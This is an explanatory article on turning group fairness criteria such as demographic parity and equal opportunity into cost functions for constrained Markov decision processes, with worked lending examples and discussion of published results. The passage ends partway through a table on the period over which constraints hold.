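# Fairness constraints on reinforcement-learning policies: turning fairness principles into cost functions

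## What is a fairness constraint on a decision policy?

A fairness constraint on a decision policy is a limit on how unfair the policy can be, according to some chosen measure. A policy here is a rule for making the same kind of decision repeatedly, such as whom to lend to, whom to treat, or whom to release on bail. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that finds such rules by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Without a constraint, it searches for the rule that earns the most reward, regardless of how that rule affects people. A fairness constraint restricts the search to rules that stay within the limit.

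Much of the literature uses the example of a bank that lends repeatedly to the same population. The repetition matters because each decision affects the applicant's situation the next time they apply.

### A bank that lends more than once

*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) gives a simple lending example. Each applicant has a true chance of repaying a loan, which the bank doesn't know. The bank keeps two running counts for each applicant, α and β, and its average estimate of the chance is α/(α+β). The pair of counts serves as a credit score. A repaid loan adds one to α, and a default adds one to β. A refusal adds some amount τ to β, on the reasoning that a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and end up poorer.

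An applicant with α = 6 and β = 4 has an estimated 0.60 chance of repaying. The estimate rises to about 0.64 after a repaid loan and falls to about 0.55 after a default. Refusing the loan costs the bank nothing immediately, but if τ is 0.5, it lowers the estimate to about 0.57, which makes the applicant a worse risk for the bank later.

Modellers disagree about that last step. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) assume that a refused applicant's score stays the same, though they note that a denied credit inquiry can lower a real score, but only slightly compared with a default. Under their assumption, a bank that refuses everyone leaves the population's scores unchanged, whereas it would gradually lower them if refusals reduced scores.

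Wen and colleagues' bank is an instance of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated decisions. An MDP has states (here the two counts, together with the applicant's group), actions (offer or refuse), and a reward for each action in each state. It also has a distribution over starting states and a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Its value is the expected discounted return,

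$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where r is the reward and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a profit ten rounds away counts for about a third of the same profit now.

### Costs and thresholds

A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions. Each cost function C_i attaches a number to every state and action, just as the reward does, and comes with a threshold d_i. In the definition that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, the problem becomes

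$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where J_{C_i}(π) is the expected discounted total of cost i, computed by the same formula as the return with C_i in place of r. The threshold, or tolerance, is the largest expected total the constraint allows. Nothing in the definition fixes what a cost measures. For a factory robot it might be damage to the plant, and for a bank it might be each decision's contribution to a gap between two groups of applicants. The cap applies to an expectation, so it limits what happens on average and gives no promise about any single applicant.

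Both the reward and the costs become much easier to handle through the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) defines it as

$$\nu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Later visits count for less, as later rewards do, and the factor (1−γ) makes the entries add up to one. The expected reward at any moment is a sum over pairs: the chance of being in the pair, times the reward that the pair carries. That reward is the same at every moment, so one can pull it out of the sum over time. What remains is the occupancy measure:

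$$(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad (1-\gamma)\,J_{C_i}(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,C_i(s,a).$$

Both are linear in ν. Every pair has a fixed price, and the policy only changes how much of each pair it buys.

Neither is linear in the policy itself, as a toy example shows. Suppose a single refusal shuts an applicant out of credit for good, and γ is 0.9. A bank that always lends puts all its occupancy on "good standing, offer". A bank that decides by a fair coin toss each round puts only about 0.09 there, because most applicants are refused early and never return. If the bank instead tosses the coin once per applicant, at the start, and sticks to the result, the occupancy is 0.5, the average of always lending and never lending. Choosing between two policies once at the start therefore averages their occupancy measures, but averaging their lending probabilities in each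 round does not.

Tossing the coin once requires the bank to remember the result, but a memoryless policy can produce the same occupancies. Dividing the occupancy of the state-action pair (0.5) by the occupancy of the state (0.55) gives 10/11, and lending with that probability in every round produces the same occupancy for every state-action pair. The blog post proves that this division always works, so memoryless policies are enough to solve a constrained MDP.

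It also describes which occupancy measures are possible at all. For each state, the time a policy spends there must equal the time that starts there plus the discounted time that flows in from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a \nu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

with μ the starting distribution and P the transition probabilities. These equations are linear too, and each cost constraint adds one more linear inequality. With finitely many states and known transitions, then, a constrained MDP is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Recent theory such as *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) still starts from this form. So a lot hangs on whether a fairness criterion is linear in the occupancy measure. When it is, fairness costs almost nothing in extra mathematics.

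### Reward, benefit and welfare

Papers in this area use "reward" and "utility" to mean at least three different things, and switching between these meanings within an argument leads to errors.

The decision-maker's reward is what the policy maximises. For the bank, this is profit, from which Wen and colleagues subtract a term for risk. Individual benefit is what the applicant receives. Wen and colleagues call this the "agent reward" and count a loan offer as 1 and a refusal as 0. Liu and colleagues instead use the expected change in the borrower's credit score, which can be negative.

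An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, while repayment raises the borrower's score by 1 and default lowers it by 2. Lending to an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying costs the bank 0.25 on average and raises the applicant's score by 0.25. If the chance is 60%, the bank loses 1 on average and the applicant's score falls by 0.2. Both applicants benefit from a loan if benefit is measured by offers, but the second is better off without one if it is measured by scores.

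Jabbari and Wang (2026) sort applicants this way in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, and call those like the first "investment candidates". In principle, a loan can also be "extractive", meaning profitable for the bank but harmful on average to the borrower. Their basic model, like that of Liu and colleagues, rules out such loans by assuming that the bank's break-even point is at least as strict as the borrower's. This is a strong assumption about lending, and some of the reassuring results about profit-seeking banks depend on it.

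Social welfare summarises how well everyone affected by a decision is doing. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, write it as a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = Σ w_i u_i. Equal weights give the utilitarian total associated with Jeremy Bentham, while putting all the weight on whoever is worst off gives the rule associated with John Rawls. Hu and Chen also show that for any set of decisions a classifier makes, there are weights under which a social planner with the same budget would have made the same decisions. A profit-maximising lending rule therefore implies a set of weights that nobody chose, and we can ask whether anyone would defend them.

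A designer may merge the quantities on purpose. *SCALES* (Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh, 2022), a framework for writing fairness principles as parts of a constrained MDP, defines the total reward as a welfare function of the individual rewards plus a shared term such as expense. In its example, a government decides who gets subsidised health care, and a government plausibly cares about both welfare and expense. A bank's reward has no welfare term unless the designer adds one. Constraining the gap in benefit between two groups doesn't add one, because the gap can close when the better-off group loses benefit.

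### What the criteria compare

Group criteria require some average, such as the approval rate, to be nearly the same across groups that differ in a protected attribute such as race or gender. Individual criteria require the policy to treat people similarly if they are alike in the respects that matter. Causal criteria limit how much the protected attribute itself affects a decision or its outcome, sometimes only through causal paths that someone has judged illegitimate.

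These families of criteria can conflict on the same facts. In the health-care example, suppose women in the population are sicker than men. A causal criterion that lets gender affect subsidies through health allows the government to subsidise more women, but a group criterion that requires equal subsidy rates forbids it. The families also overlap slightly. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats counterfactual fairness, which compares a person with the same person under a different protected attribute, as both causal and individual.

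### Constraints, penalties and new objectives

Instead of capping unfairness, a designer could subtract it from the reward, maximising J(π) − c·J_C(π) for some fixed coefficient c. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. The coefficient sets how much performance offsets each unit of violation, but the resulting level of violation is known only after training, so the designer has to find a suitable coefficient by trial and error. In one of their demonstrations, which involved removing half of a neural network's parameters, it took seven full training runs to find a coefficient that gave a result near the target.

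Sometimes no coefficient works. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a problem with one state and two actions, which one can read as a bank that loses one unit on every loan of a certain kind and must approve at least half of them. The best policy approves exactly half. Replace the requirement with a bonus of c per approval, and for c below 1 the bank approves nobody, while for c above 1 it approves everybody. At c = 1 every approval rate does equally well, and nothing in the objective picks out one half. The difficulty is general. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that one cannot express goals of this class, constrained MDPs among them, as a single reward function that stays fixed over time. (Algorithms that keep adjusting c during training get round this, and many solvers for constrained MDPs do so.)

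Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make policies more accountable. Raising a permitted gap from 0.02 to 0.05 visibly changes the requirement, and outsiders can check whether the policy meets the new figure, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient passes for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference better, and that a policy that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new data.

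The case for constraints seems strongest when a law or regulator sets the threshold. If a bank chooses 0.05 because a lower threshold would sharply reduce its profits, it is trading fairness against profit just as it would with a penalty term, though the threshold is still easier to audit. The choice between a constraint and a penalty may matter less for who gets hurt. Liu and colleagues also tried their fairness criteria as penalty terms and reached qualitatively the same findings as with hard constraints.

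Changing the objective is a bigger step, because the policy no longer maximises only the decision-maker's reward. The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes a common choice called the generalised Gini function. It sorts the parties' returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with a fixed weight for each rank. Putting all the weight on the lowest rank gives Rawls's rule.

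*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same welfare function after taking expected returns. If a fair coin decides which of two applicants gets a single loan, each applicant expects half a loan, so the worse-off expectation is one half. But one applicant gets nothing after every toss, so the average of the worst-off result is zero. The SCALES framework applies its welfare function at every step and would score the coin toss at zero. Either way, the policy weighs people's returns as the designer specified but doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum return.

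Liu and colleagues also discuss the reverse problem, which is to maximise a group's average score improvement with a floor on the bank's utility as the constraint.

### Where the idea came from

Constrained MDPs were studied before they were applied to fairness. Researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, which typically considers a controller with several aims, such as short delays and high throughput. Reinforcement-learning researchers later adopted the framework for safety. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues presented an algorithm that trained simulated robots to move while keeping a separate cost near or below its limit throughout training. The fairness papers use the definitions from that work almost unchanged.

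The fairness criteria came from work on classifiers, which judge each person once. Demographic parity requires that groups receive the same average outcome. Equal opportunity requires this only among qualified people. Wen and colleagues trace the first to Calders and colleagues in 2009 and the second to Hardt and colleagues in 2016.

Also in 2016, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues) began the study of fairness in sequential problems with a rather different constraint, that an algorithm must never prefer one action to another with a higher long-term reward. The optimal policy satisfies this constraint, but any algorithm that satisfies it exactly throughout learning needs time exponential in the number of states to approach that policy.

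Liu and colleagues gave the reason to combine the two lines of work in 2018. They showed that a single round of lending under demographic parity or equal opportunity can lower the average score of the group these criteria are meant to protect, in cases where an unconstrained bank would not have lowered it. In response, Wen and colleagues (2019) applied the classifier criteria to an MDP as constraints on average individual benefit, using methods from the constrained-MDP literature. *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) applied constrained MDPs to recommender systems. The SCALES framework (2022) introduced a common format for many fairness principles, and *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a constrained MDP to keep groups' outcomes close across several tasks at once.

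Fairness constraints don't fit perfectly into the framework of constrained MDPs. Jabbari and Wang point out that work on constrained MDPs mostly limits a cost that depends on the state, whereas fairness constraints try to equalise statistics across groups. A robot's damage can be added up action by action, but a gap between two groups' approval rates can't be assigned to any single loan, so someone has to work out how to divide it among the loans.

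## How does a group fairness criterion become a cost?

The gap between two groups' approval rates is a property of all the loan decisions together, but one can divide it among the individual decisions so that the parts add up to the gap. This works for demographic parity as long as nobody's group membership changes. Equal opportunity is harder because a bank's decisions can change who counts as qualified.

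### Demographic parity as a signed cost

Each state is a pair s = (z, x), where z is the person's group and x is everything else, such as a credit score. The individual benefit is b(s,a), for instance 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a refusal, and p_z is group z's share of the population at the start.

If z never changes, group z makes up the same share p_z in every round, whatever the policy does. Its entries in the occupancy measure therefore always add up to p_z, and dividing by p_z gives the group's average benefit:

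$$B_z(\pi)=\frac{1}{p_z}\sum_{x,a}\nu_\pi\big((z,x),a\big)\,b\big((z,x),a\big).$$

The gap between groups 1 and 2 is then a single sum over states and actions:

$$B_1(\pi)-B_2(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,C(s,a),\qquad C(s,a)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,b(s,a)/p_1 & \text{if } z=1,\\ -\,b(s,a)/p_2 & \text{if } z=2.\end{cases}$$

So the gap is the expected value of one cost function, which is positive for one group and negative for the other. Limiting the gap in both directions takes two inequalities, gap ≤ ε and −gap ≤ ε. These are ordinary constraints of a constrained MDP with cost functions C and −C. (If one states them as discounted totals J_C, the threshold is ε/(1−γ).)

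Suppose the majority makes up 80% of applicants and the minority 20%, and the bank approves 70% of majority applications and 50% of minority ones. A majority approval has a cost of 1/0.8 = 1.25, a minority approval has a cost of −1/0.2 = −5, and a refusal has a cost of 0. Out of every 100 decisions, 56 are majority approvals and 10 are minority approvals, so the expected cost is 0.56 × 1.25 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If the tolerance is 0.1, the bank violates the constraint.

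The bank could comply by approving two more minority applicants or eight fewer majority applicants per 100 decisions. Either change reduces the gap to 0.1, and a bank that maximises profit will choose whichever loses it less money.

The negative costs can be removed without changing which policies satisfy the constraint. The occupancy measure adds up to one, so adding 5 to every cost raises every policy's expected cost by 5, and raising the threshold by 5 keeps the constraint the same. The cost is then 6.25 for a majority approval, 0 for a minority approval and 5 for any refusal, with a threshold of 5.1.

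Some rules about ratios are also linear. For example, the rule that the minority's approval rate must be at least four fifths of the majority's can be written as 0.8·B₁ − B₂ ≤ 0. A majority approval then has a cost of 1, a minority approval still has a cost of −5, and the threshold is zero. The bank in the example also fails this test, because 0.56 − 0.50 is positive.

The derivation doesn't depend on how people move between states. If a refusal lowers minority applicants' scores more than majority applicants', the occupancy measure changes but the cost function doesn't. Wen and colleagues assume that the groups share transition probabilities, but their proof uses only the fact that z stays constant, so their method already covers groups with different dynamics. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, allow each group its own transition probabilities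 and describe shared ones as a requirement of Wen and colleagues' formulation.

The derivation also works when applicants compete for a limited budget and the bank has to decide on several at once. Wen, Bastani and Topcu handle this case in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2021), the final version of their lending paper, by treating the whole batch as one state and averaging the groups' benefits over the places in the batch. The constraint stays linear, but the number of states grows exponentially with the batch size, so five applicants with 20 possible states each make 3.2 million joint states.

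*Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) applies the same structure to hiring. It writes demographic parity and quotas as limits on the expected outcome of a search through candidates. An employer can apply these limits to the final selection or to an earlier stage.

### The linear programme and its solutions

Wen and colleagues add the parity constraint to the linear programme for an ordinary MDP. Up to a constant factor in the objective, it reads

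$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\nu\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \nu\text{ satisfies the linear equations for an occupancy measure},\\ & \Big|\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,C(s,a)\Big|\le\varepsilon .\end{aligned}$$

Dividing each entry of the solution by the total for its state gives the policy. Wen and colleagues prove that this is the best fair policy whenever a fair policy exists, and that computing it takes polynomial time. In the proof, they show that every fair policy has an occupancy measure that satisfies the constraints, and that every ν that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of a fair policy with the same reward.

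However, a fair policy may not exist. In Wen and colleagues' example, majority members receive nothing in the first round and a benefit of 1 in every later round, whatever the policy does. With γ = 1/2, this averages to 1/2. Minority members never receive anything, so the gap is 1/2 under every policy, and no policy can meet a tolerance below 1/2. A lender that measured benefit by its customers' wealth could face a similar problem if its loans affected that wealth too little to close the gap.

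A small change to the example shows that the best fair policy may have to randomise. In the new version, the first decision about each minority member determines all their later benefits. One action leads to a benefit of 2 in every later round, and the other leads to nothing. The minority's average is then either 1 or 0, and the gap is 1/2 in either case. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, therefore fails, but choosing the action by a fair coin toss brings the minority's average to 1/2 and closes the gap. An MDP without constraints never requires randomising, because at least one of its optimal policies is deterministic.

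The policy needs little randomisation. If the linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, and counting the constraints that meet there shows that each binding cost constraint adds at most one state in which the policy must randomise. With two groups and one gap to limit, the bank needs a lottery for at most one kind of applicant, such as minority applicants with one particular score. Those applicants could get different answers despite having identical records.

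Wen and colleagues also show that a fair policy is guaranteed to exist if the benefit depends only on the action, not on the state. Loan offers meet this condition. A bank that approves a random 30% of applicants gives each group an average benefit of 0.3. A bank that refuses everyone also satisfies parity exactly, so a fair policy may still be unattractive.

Liu and colleagues measure benefit by the change in credit score, which doesn't meet the condition because the same loan helps a likely repayer and harms a likely defaulter. A fair policy still exists in their model because they assume that refusals leave scores unchanged, so refusing everyone gives each group a benefit of zero. That argument would fail if refusals lowered scores by different amounts for different people. Satija and colleagues put no condition on benefits and instead assume that the designer already has a policy that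 meets the constraint by some margin.

### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Equal opportunity compares only the qualified members of each group. Wen and colleagues take this to mean people who are qualified at the start. Each group's qualified share of the population is fixed before the policy makes any decision, so the same derivation works with that share in place of the group's full share. Approvals of unqualified people have zero cost, so the constraint does not limit how the policy treats them.

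Equalised odds requires the groups' rates to match among qualified people and, separately, among unqualified people. Enforcing both conditions requires a second signed cost and two more inequalities.

The bank from the earlier example illustrates all three criteria. The table shows how many of every 100 applicants are in each category, how many of them the bank approves, and what each approval costs.

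| | Applicants | Approved | Cost for demographic parity | Cost for equal opportunity | Second cost for equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, qualified | 50 | 45 | +1.25 | +2 | 0 |
| Majority, unqualified | 30 | 11 | +1.25 | 0 | +3.33 |
| Minority, qualified | 10 | 9 | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| Minority, unqualified | 10 | 1 | −5 | 0 | −10 |
| Expected cost (the gap) | | | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |

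The bank approves 90% of qualified applicants in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity exactly. It violates demographic parity, partly because fewer minority applicants are qualified. It also violates equalised odds, because it approves 37% of unqualified majority applicants and only 10% of unqualified minority applicants.

Satija and colleagues present the three criteria as the same linear programme, with a different list of subgroups to compare for each. They describe demographic parity as comparing all possible pairs and the other two as comparing only some of them. But dividing each group by qualification and then comparing every pair of the resulting subgroups would also forbid the bank from approving qualified people more often than unqualified ones. Demographic parity does not require this, so it has to compare the undivided groups.

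If people's qualification can change later, their current state no longer shows whether they started out qualified. A criterion that uses initial qualification then requires the designer to add a permanent label to the state, which at most doubles the number of states.

### When decisions change who is qualified

The two ways of defining qualification can give very different approval rates. Suppose 50 minority applicants are qualified at the start. The bank approves 20 and refuses 30, and the 30 lose their qualification because they were refused. In the second round, the bank approves all 20 who are still qualified. Its second-round approval rate is 100% of those currently qualified, but only 40% of those qualified at the start. Using current qualification therefore hides the harm done by the earlier refusals, while using qualification at the start leaves out anyone who becomes qualified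 later, for instance by repaying a first loan.

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, use current qualification and apply the constraint at every step. Let N_z be the occupancy of "qualified and approved" in group z, and let D_z be the occupancy of "qualified". The group's rate is N_z/D_z. Both numbers now depend on the policy, and limiting the gap to ε means

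$$\frac{N_1}{D_1}-\frac{N_2}{D_2}\le\varepsilon\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N_1D_2-N_2D_1\le\varepsilon\,D_1D_2 ,$$

together with the same inequality for the opposite gap. The unknowns multiply one another, so the constraint is quadratic.

This changes which policies one can combine. Suppose policy A leaves 80% of the majority group and 20% of the minority group qualified, and approves 90% of qualified people in both groups. Policy B leaves 20% of the majority group and 80% of the minority group qualified, and approves 10% of qualified people in both groups. Each policy satisfies equal opportunity exactly.

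A coin toss now decides which policy applies to each person. Of 200 majority members, 100 are qualified, and A approves 72 of those while B approves 2, for a total of 74. Of 200 minority members, 100 are qualified, and A approves 18 of those while B approves 8, for a total of 26. Both policies are perfectly fair on their own, but their average has a gap of 48 percentage points in approval rates among qualified people. This could not happen with a linear constraint, because any average of policies that satisfy it also satisfies it.

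Approving everyone still satisfies equal opportunity, so a fair policy exists in this setting. The difficulty is finding the best one. Deng and colleagues note that linear programmes with quadratic constraints are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They use approximations and the commercial solver Gurobi. Their lending experiment has only five credit-score levels and eight steps, and they give the solver up to 300 seconds per problem.

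The worst-case label may overstate the difficulty of some versions of the problem. A constraint that compares one ratio with a fixed number is still linear. For example, suppose a quota reserves at least 30% of jobs for group 2. The ratio's denominator is total hires, which depends on the policy, but if H₁ and H₂ are the expected numbers of hires from groups 1 and 2, the quota can be written as 0.3·H₁ − 0.7·H₂ ≤ 0.

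The same trick helps with equal opportunity. We fix a target rate c and require both groups' rates to lie within ε/2 of it. The upper limit becomes N_z − (c + ε/2)·D_z ≤ 0, which is linear because c is a known number, and the lower limit works the same way. Solving the linear programme for many closely spaced values of c and keeping the best result gives a policy that meets the tolerance and earns at least as much reward as any policy that meets a slightly tighter tolerance.

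That works for a single constraint on rates pooled over all rounds, if the bank can observe who is qualified, for example by who passed an exam. A separate constraint at each of eight steps would need eight targets, and trying every combination of 20 values per target would mean solving about 26 billion linear programmes.

Lenders usually can't observe whether an applicant is qualified, because being qualified means that the applicant will repay. In Deng and colleagues' model, the bank sees only the score x, but the next state also depends on the hidden qualification. The model therefore needs a constraint that the policy treats qualified and unqualified people with the same score alike. This constraint isn't linear either, and it is needed even when the fairness criterion is demographic parity.

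Another coin toss shows why. Suppose that under policy A, 80 of the 100 people who reach a score of 50 are qualified, and A approves all 100. Under policy B, only 20 of the 100 people who reach that score are qualified, and B refuses all 100. If a coin toss assigns people to A or B, the bank approves 80% of qualified people with that score and 20% of unqualified people. No rule based on the current score alone can do that. A bank that remembered each person's coin toss could, so allowing policies with memory removes this non-linearity. The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

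Wen and colleagues' linear programme for equal opportunity avoids the problem by including qualification in the state, so the policy can observe it. Their own lending example doesn't quite fit, because an applicant is qualified if their true chance of repaying is high enough, and the bank doesn't know that chance. The probability that an applicant is qualified can replace the qualified/unqualified label if qualification never changes and the state summarises everything the bank has learned about it. Approving an applicant who is qualified with probability 0.6 then counts as 0.6 of a qualified approval, and the constraint is linear again.

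### Are fairness constraints a different kind of constraint?

Some researchers say that fairness constraints differ in kind from the constraints of a constrained MDP. Wen and colleagues say this is because fairness constraints equalise statistics across groups. Satija and colleagues say that the constraints of a constrained MDP differ from one another only in their reward signal, while a fairness constraint combines the returns of populations that may also have different dynamics.

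A lemma in Satija and colleagues' own appendix shows that the difference disappears in their setting. For any reward function g, the whole population's return is the sum of the groups' returns weighted by their shares:

$$J(g)=\sum_z p_z\,J_z(g).$$

Let g be the benefit divided by p₁ for members of group 1, the negative of the benefit divided by p₂ for members of group 2, and zero for everyone else. The group shares p₁ and p₂ cancel, so J(g) equals J₁ − J₂, where both returns now use the benefit as the reward. A single reward signal in a single MDP therefore captures the gap, even when the groups have different dynamics, because group membership is part of the state.

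Wen and colleagues come close to the same conclusion. They call their fairness constraint novel and say the key insight is that it is a linear inequality in the occupancy measure. Every constraint in a constrained MDP has that form, so only the choice of cost function is new, and software for constrained MDPs can handle it without modification.

No fixed cost function can reproduce the gap between group averages when the policy can change the size of the groups, because the gap is then a difference between two ratios whose denominators depend on the policy. This happens with equal opportunity when it is based on current qualification. It can also happen with demographic parity if the protected attribute is something like disability, which a medical treatment decision might affect. Wen and colleagues suggest that fairness criteria may not make sense for attributes that change. Defining groups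 by people's status at the start makes the constraint linear again but slightly changes what it measures.

Criteria that compare something other than averages can't be written as cost functions either. For example, the occupancy measure doesn't determine the median person's total benefit, so no cost function can constrain that benefit. When qualification is hidden from the bank, demographic parity is still an ordinary cost, but the bank has to choose from a restricted set of policies that the usual linear programme can't describe.

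### More than two groups

With k groups there are k(k−1)/2 gaps, and each needs two inequalities. Ten groups have 45 gaps and need 90 inequalities. Satija et al. and Deng et al. both compare every pair of groups.

This growth is avoidable when the group averages are linear. In the earlier version of their paper, Wen and colleagues add one unknown, c, to the linear programme, which the solver chooses along with the policy, and require every group's average benefit to equal c. The same method can allow gaps of up to ε by requiring c ≤ B_z ≤ c + ε for every group. This allows the same policies as comparing all pairs, because if the highest and lowest groups are within ε of each other, every other pair is too. Ten groups then need only 20 inequalities.

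Another option is to compare each group with everyone outside it, as *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) does for classifiers. The number of constraints again grows in proportion to the number of groups, but the same tolerance is now weaker. Suppose three groups make up 80%, 10% and 10% of applicants and have approval rates of 50%, 60% and 40%. The two small groups each differ from everyone else by about 11 percentage points, so the policy satisfies a tolerance of 0.12. Yet they differ from each other by 20 points.

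Small groups also produce large costs. If one group is 1% of the population and another is 80%, one approval in the smaller group shifts its average as much as 80 approvals shift the larger group's average. Estimates of the gap from data will therefore be noisy for the smallest groups.

The count rises much faster when groups can overlap, as women and people over 60 do. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 59,049 possible groups. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) gives algorithms for such problems, where the number of groups can be exponentially large.

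## Over what period must the constraint hold?

A limit on the gap between two groups needs a period as well as a threshold. A bank can keep the gap small in every round of lending or only on average over ten years. A policy that meets the limit on average may still exceed it in every round, because gaps that favor opposite groups can cancel out. The choice of period matters because each round of decisions changes people's scores in the next.

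### When equal approval rates widen the gap

Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that a fairness criterion can harm the group it is meant to protect after just one round of lending. As an invented example, suppose a bank has 400 majority applicants and 100 minority applicants, each with either a 90% or a 50% chance of repaying. The safer applicants, those with a 90% chance, make up 60% of the majority but only 20% of the minority. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 1, while a default costs the bank 4 and lowers the score by 2. Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends only to the safer applicants, and the average score rises by 0.42 in the majority and 0.14 in the minority.

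Now suppose a regulator requires equal approval rates. The bank does best by approving 60% of each group, because turning away good majority applicants would cost it more than lending to minority applicants who are bad risks. Forty of the 60 minority loans then go to people with a 50% chance of repaying, whose scores fall by 0.5 on average. The minority's average score falls by 0.06, and the gap in average scores widens by 0.48, compared with 0.28 without the constraint.

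The harm isn't inevitable. If the worse risks had a 70% chance of repaying, the same constraint would raise the minority's average score by 0.18 instead of 0.14. Liu and colleagues work out when a group's scores improve, stagnate or decline under three standard lending criteria. They also find that measurement error can widen the range of cases in which fairness criteria help. This could happen if a bank underestimates minority applicants, because the extra loans would then go to people who can repay them.

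Their model has only one step of feedback. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues simulated such systems over longer periods using Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, software for studying how automated decisions affect a population over time. They found that neither a static analysis nor a single step of feedback is enough to understand a decision system's long-term consequences.

Extending the constraint over more rounds may not fix the problem. In the preprint of their paper on stepwise constraints, Deng and colleagues attribute delayed harm to a mismatch between what the institution maximises and how well off people are. They say their own constraints don't remove this mismatch. In the example above, the bank could satisfy demographic parity in every round while minority scores kept falling.

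One response is to constrain the later outcome. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a classification algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a rule with an unfair delayed impact below a level the user chooses. Such methods need to estimate how a new rule would have affected people. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), they do this with importance sampling, which reweights recorded outcomes by how much more or less likely the new rule is to make the recorded decisions than the old rule was.

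### What a lender loses by ignoring feedback

In Wen and colleagues' lending model, a refusal lowers the applicant's estimated chance of repaying. They simulated the model to test how badly a constraint fails if the bank enforces it as though its decisions had no effect on applicants.

Wen and colleagues estimated the groups' starting distributions from credit-score data, with white applicants as the majority and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants as the minority. Before the simulation began, every applicant received some loans to give the bank a credit history. Majority applicants received more of them, because lenders often have less data on minorities. A cautious lender may then refuse minority applicants because it has little data on them, even if they are just as likely to repay, and refusing them prevents it from discovering its mistake. Wen and colleagues set the interest rate so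 that the average applicant was profitable, and chose the remaining parameters by hand.

With a tolerance of 0.1, they compared four policies:

- The race-blind policy maximises the bank's reward without a fairness constraint and ignores the applicant's group.
- The policy that ignores feedback satisfies the constraint on the assumption that the population never changes.
- Their own method takes the feedback into account.
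- The worst-case policy has to be fair however the population might change. When the benefit is simply a loan offer, this forces the bank to approve everyone with the same probability, whatever their score.

| Policy | Bank's reward (parity) | Gap (parity) | Bank's reward (equal opportunity) | Gap (equal opportunity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Ignores feedback | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
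| Wen and colleagues' method | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Worst-case | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Ignoring feedback produces a policy that violates the constraint but still reduces the parity gap by 0.28, compared with 0.32 for the method that models feedback. For equal opportunity, the two methods perform almost equally well. The simulation therefore gives fairly mild support for the claim that dynamics matter, though the effect would presumably be larger if refusals did more harm.

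The simulated bank's rewards are also hard to generalise from. The bank earns only about 4% less when it ignores credit scores than it does under the best possible policy, so it has little to gain from choosing borrowers carefully. Wen and colleagues say they aimed to understand the consequences of ignoring dynamics, not to study a real lender.

The gaps in the table are discounted averages over time. A gap of 0.10 could come from a steady 0.10 in every round, or from larger gaps that partly offset each other.

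### Four ways to set the period

Let g_t be group 1's expected benefit minus group 2's in round t, and let H be the number of rounds. The last row of the table below also uses S_z, the expected discounted total of benefits that group z receives, and D_z, the expected discounted total of its need for them.

| What the limit applies to | Formula | Is it an additive cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | $\lvert g_t\rvert\le\varepsilon$ for every $t$ | Yes for demographic parity, with a separate cost for each round |
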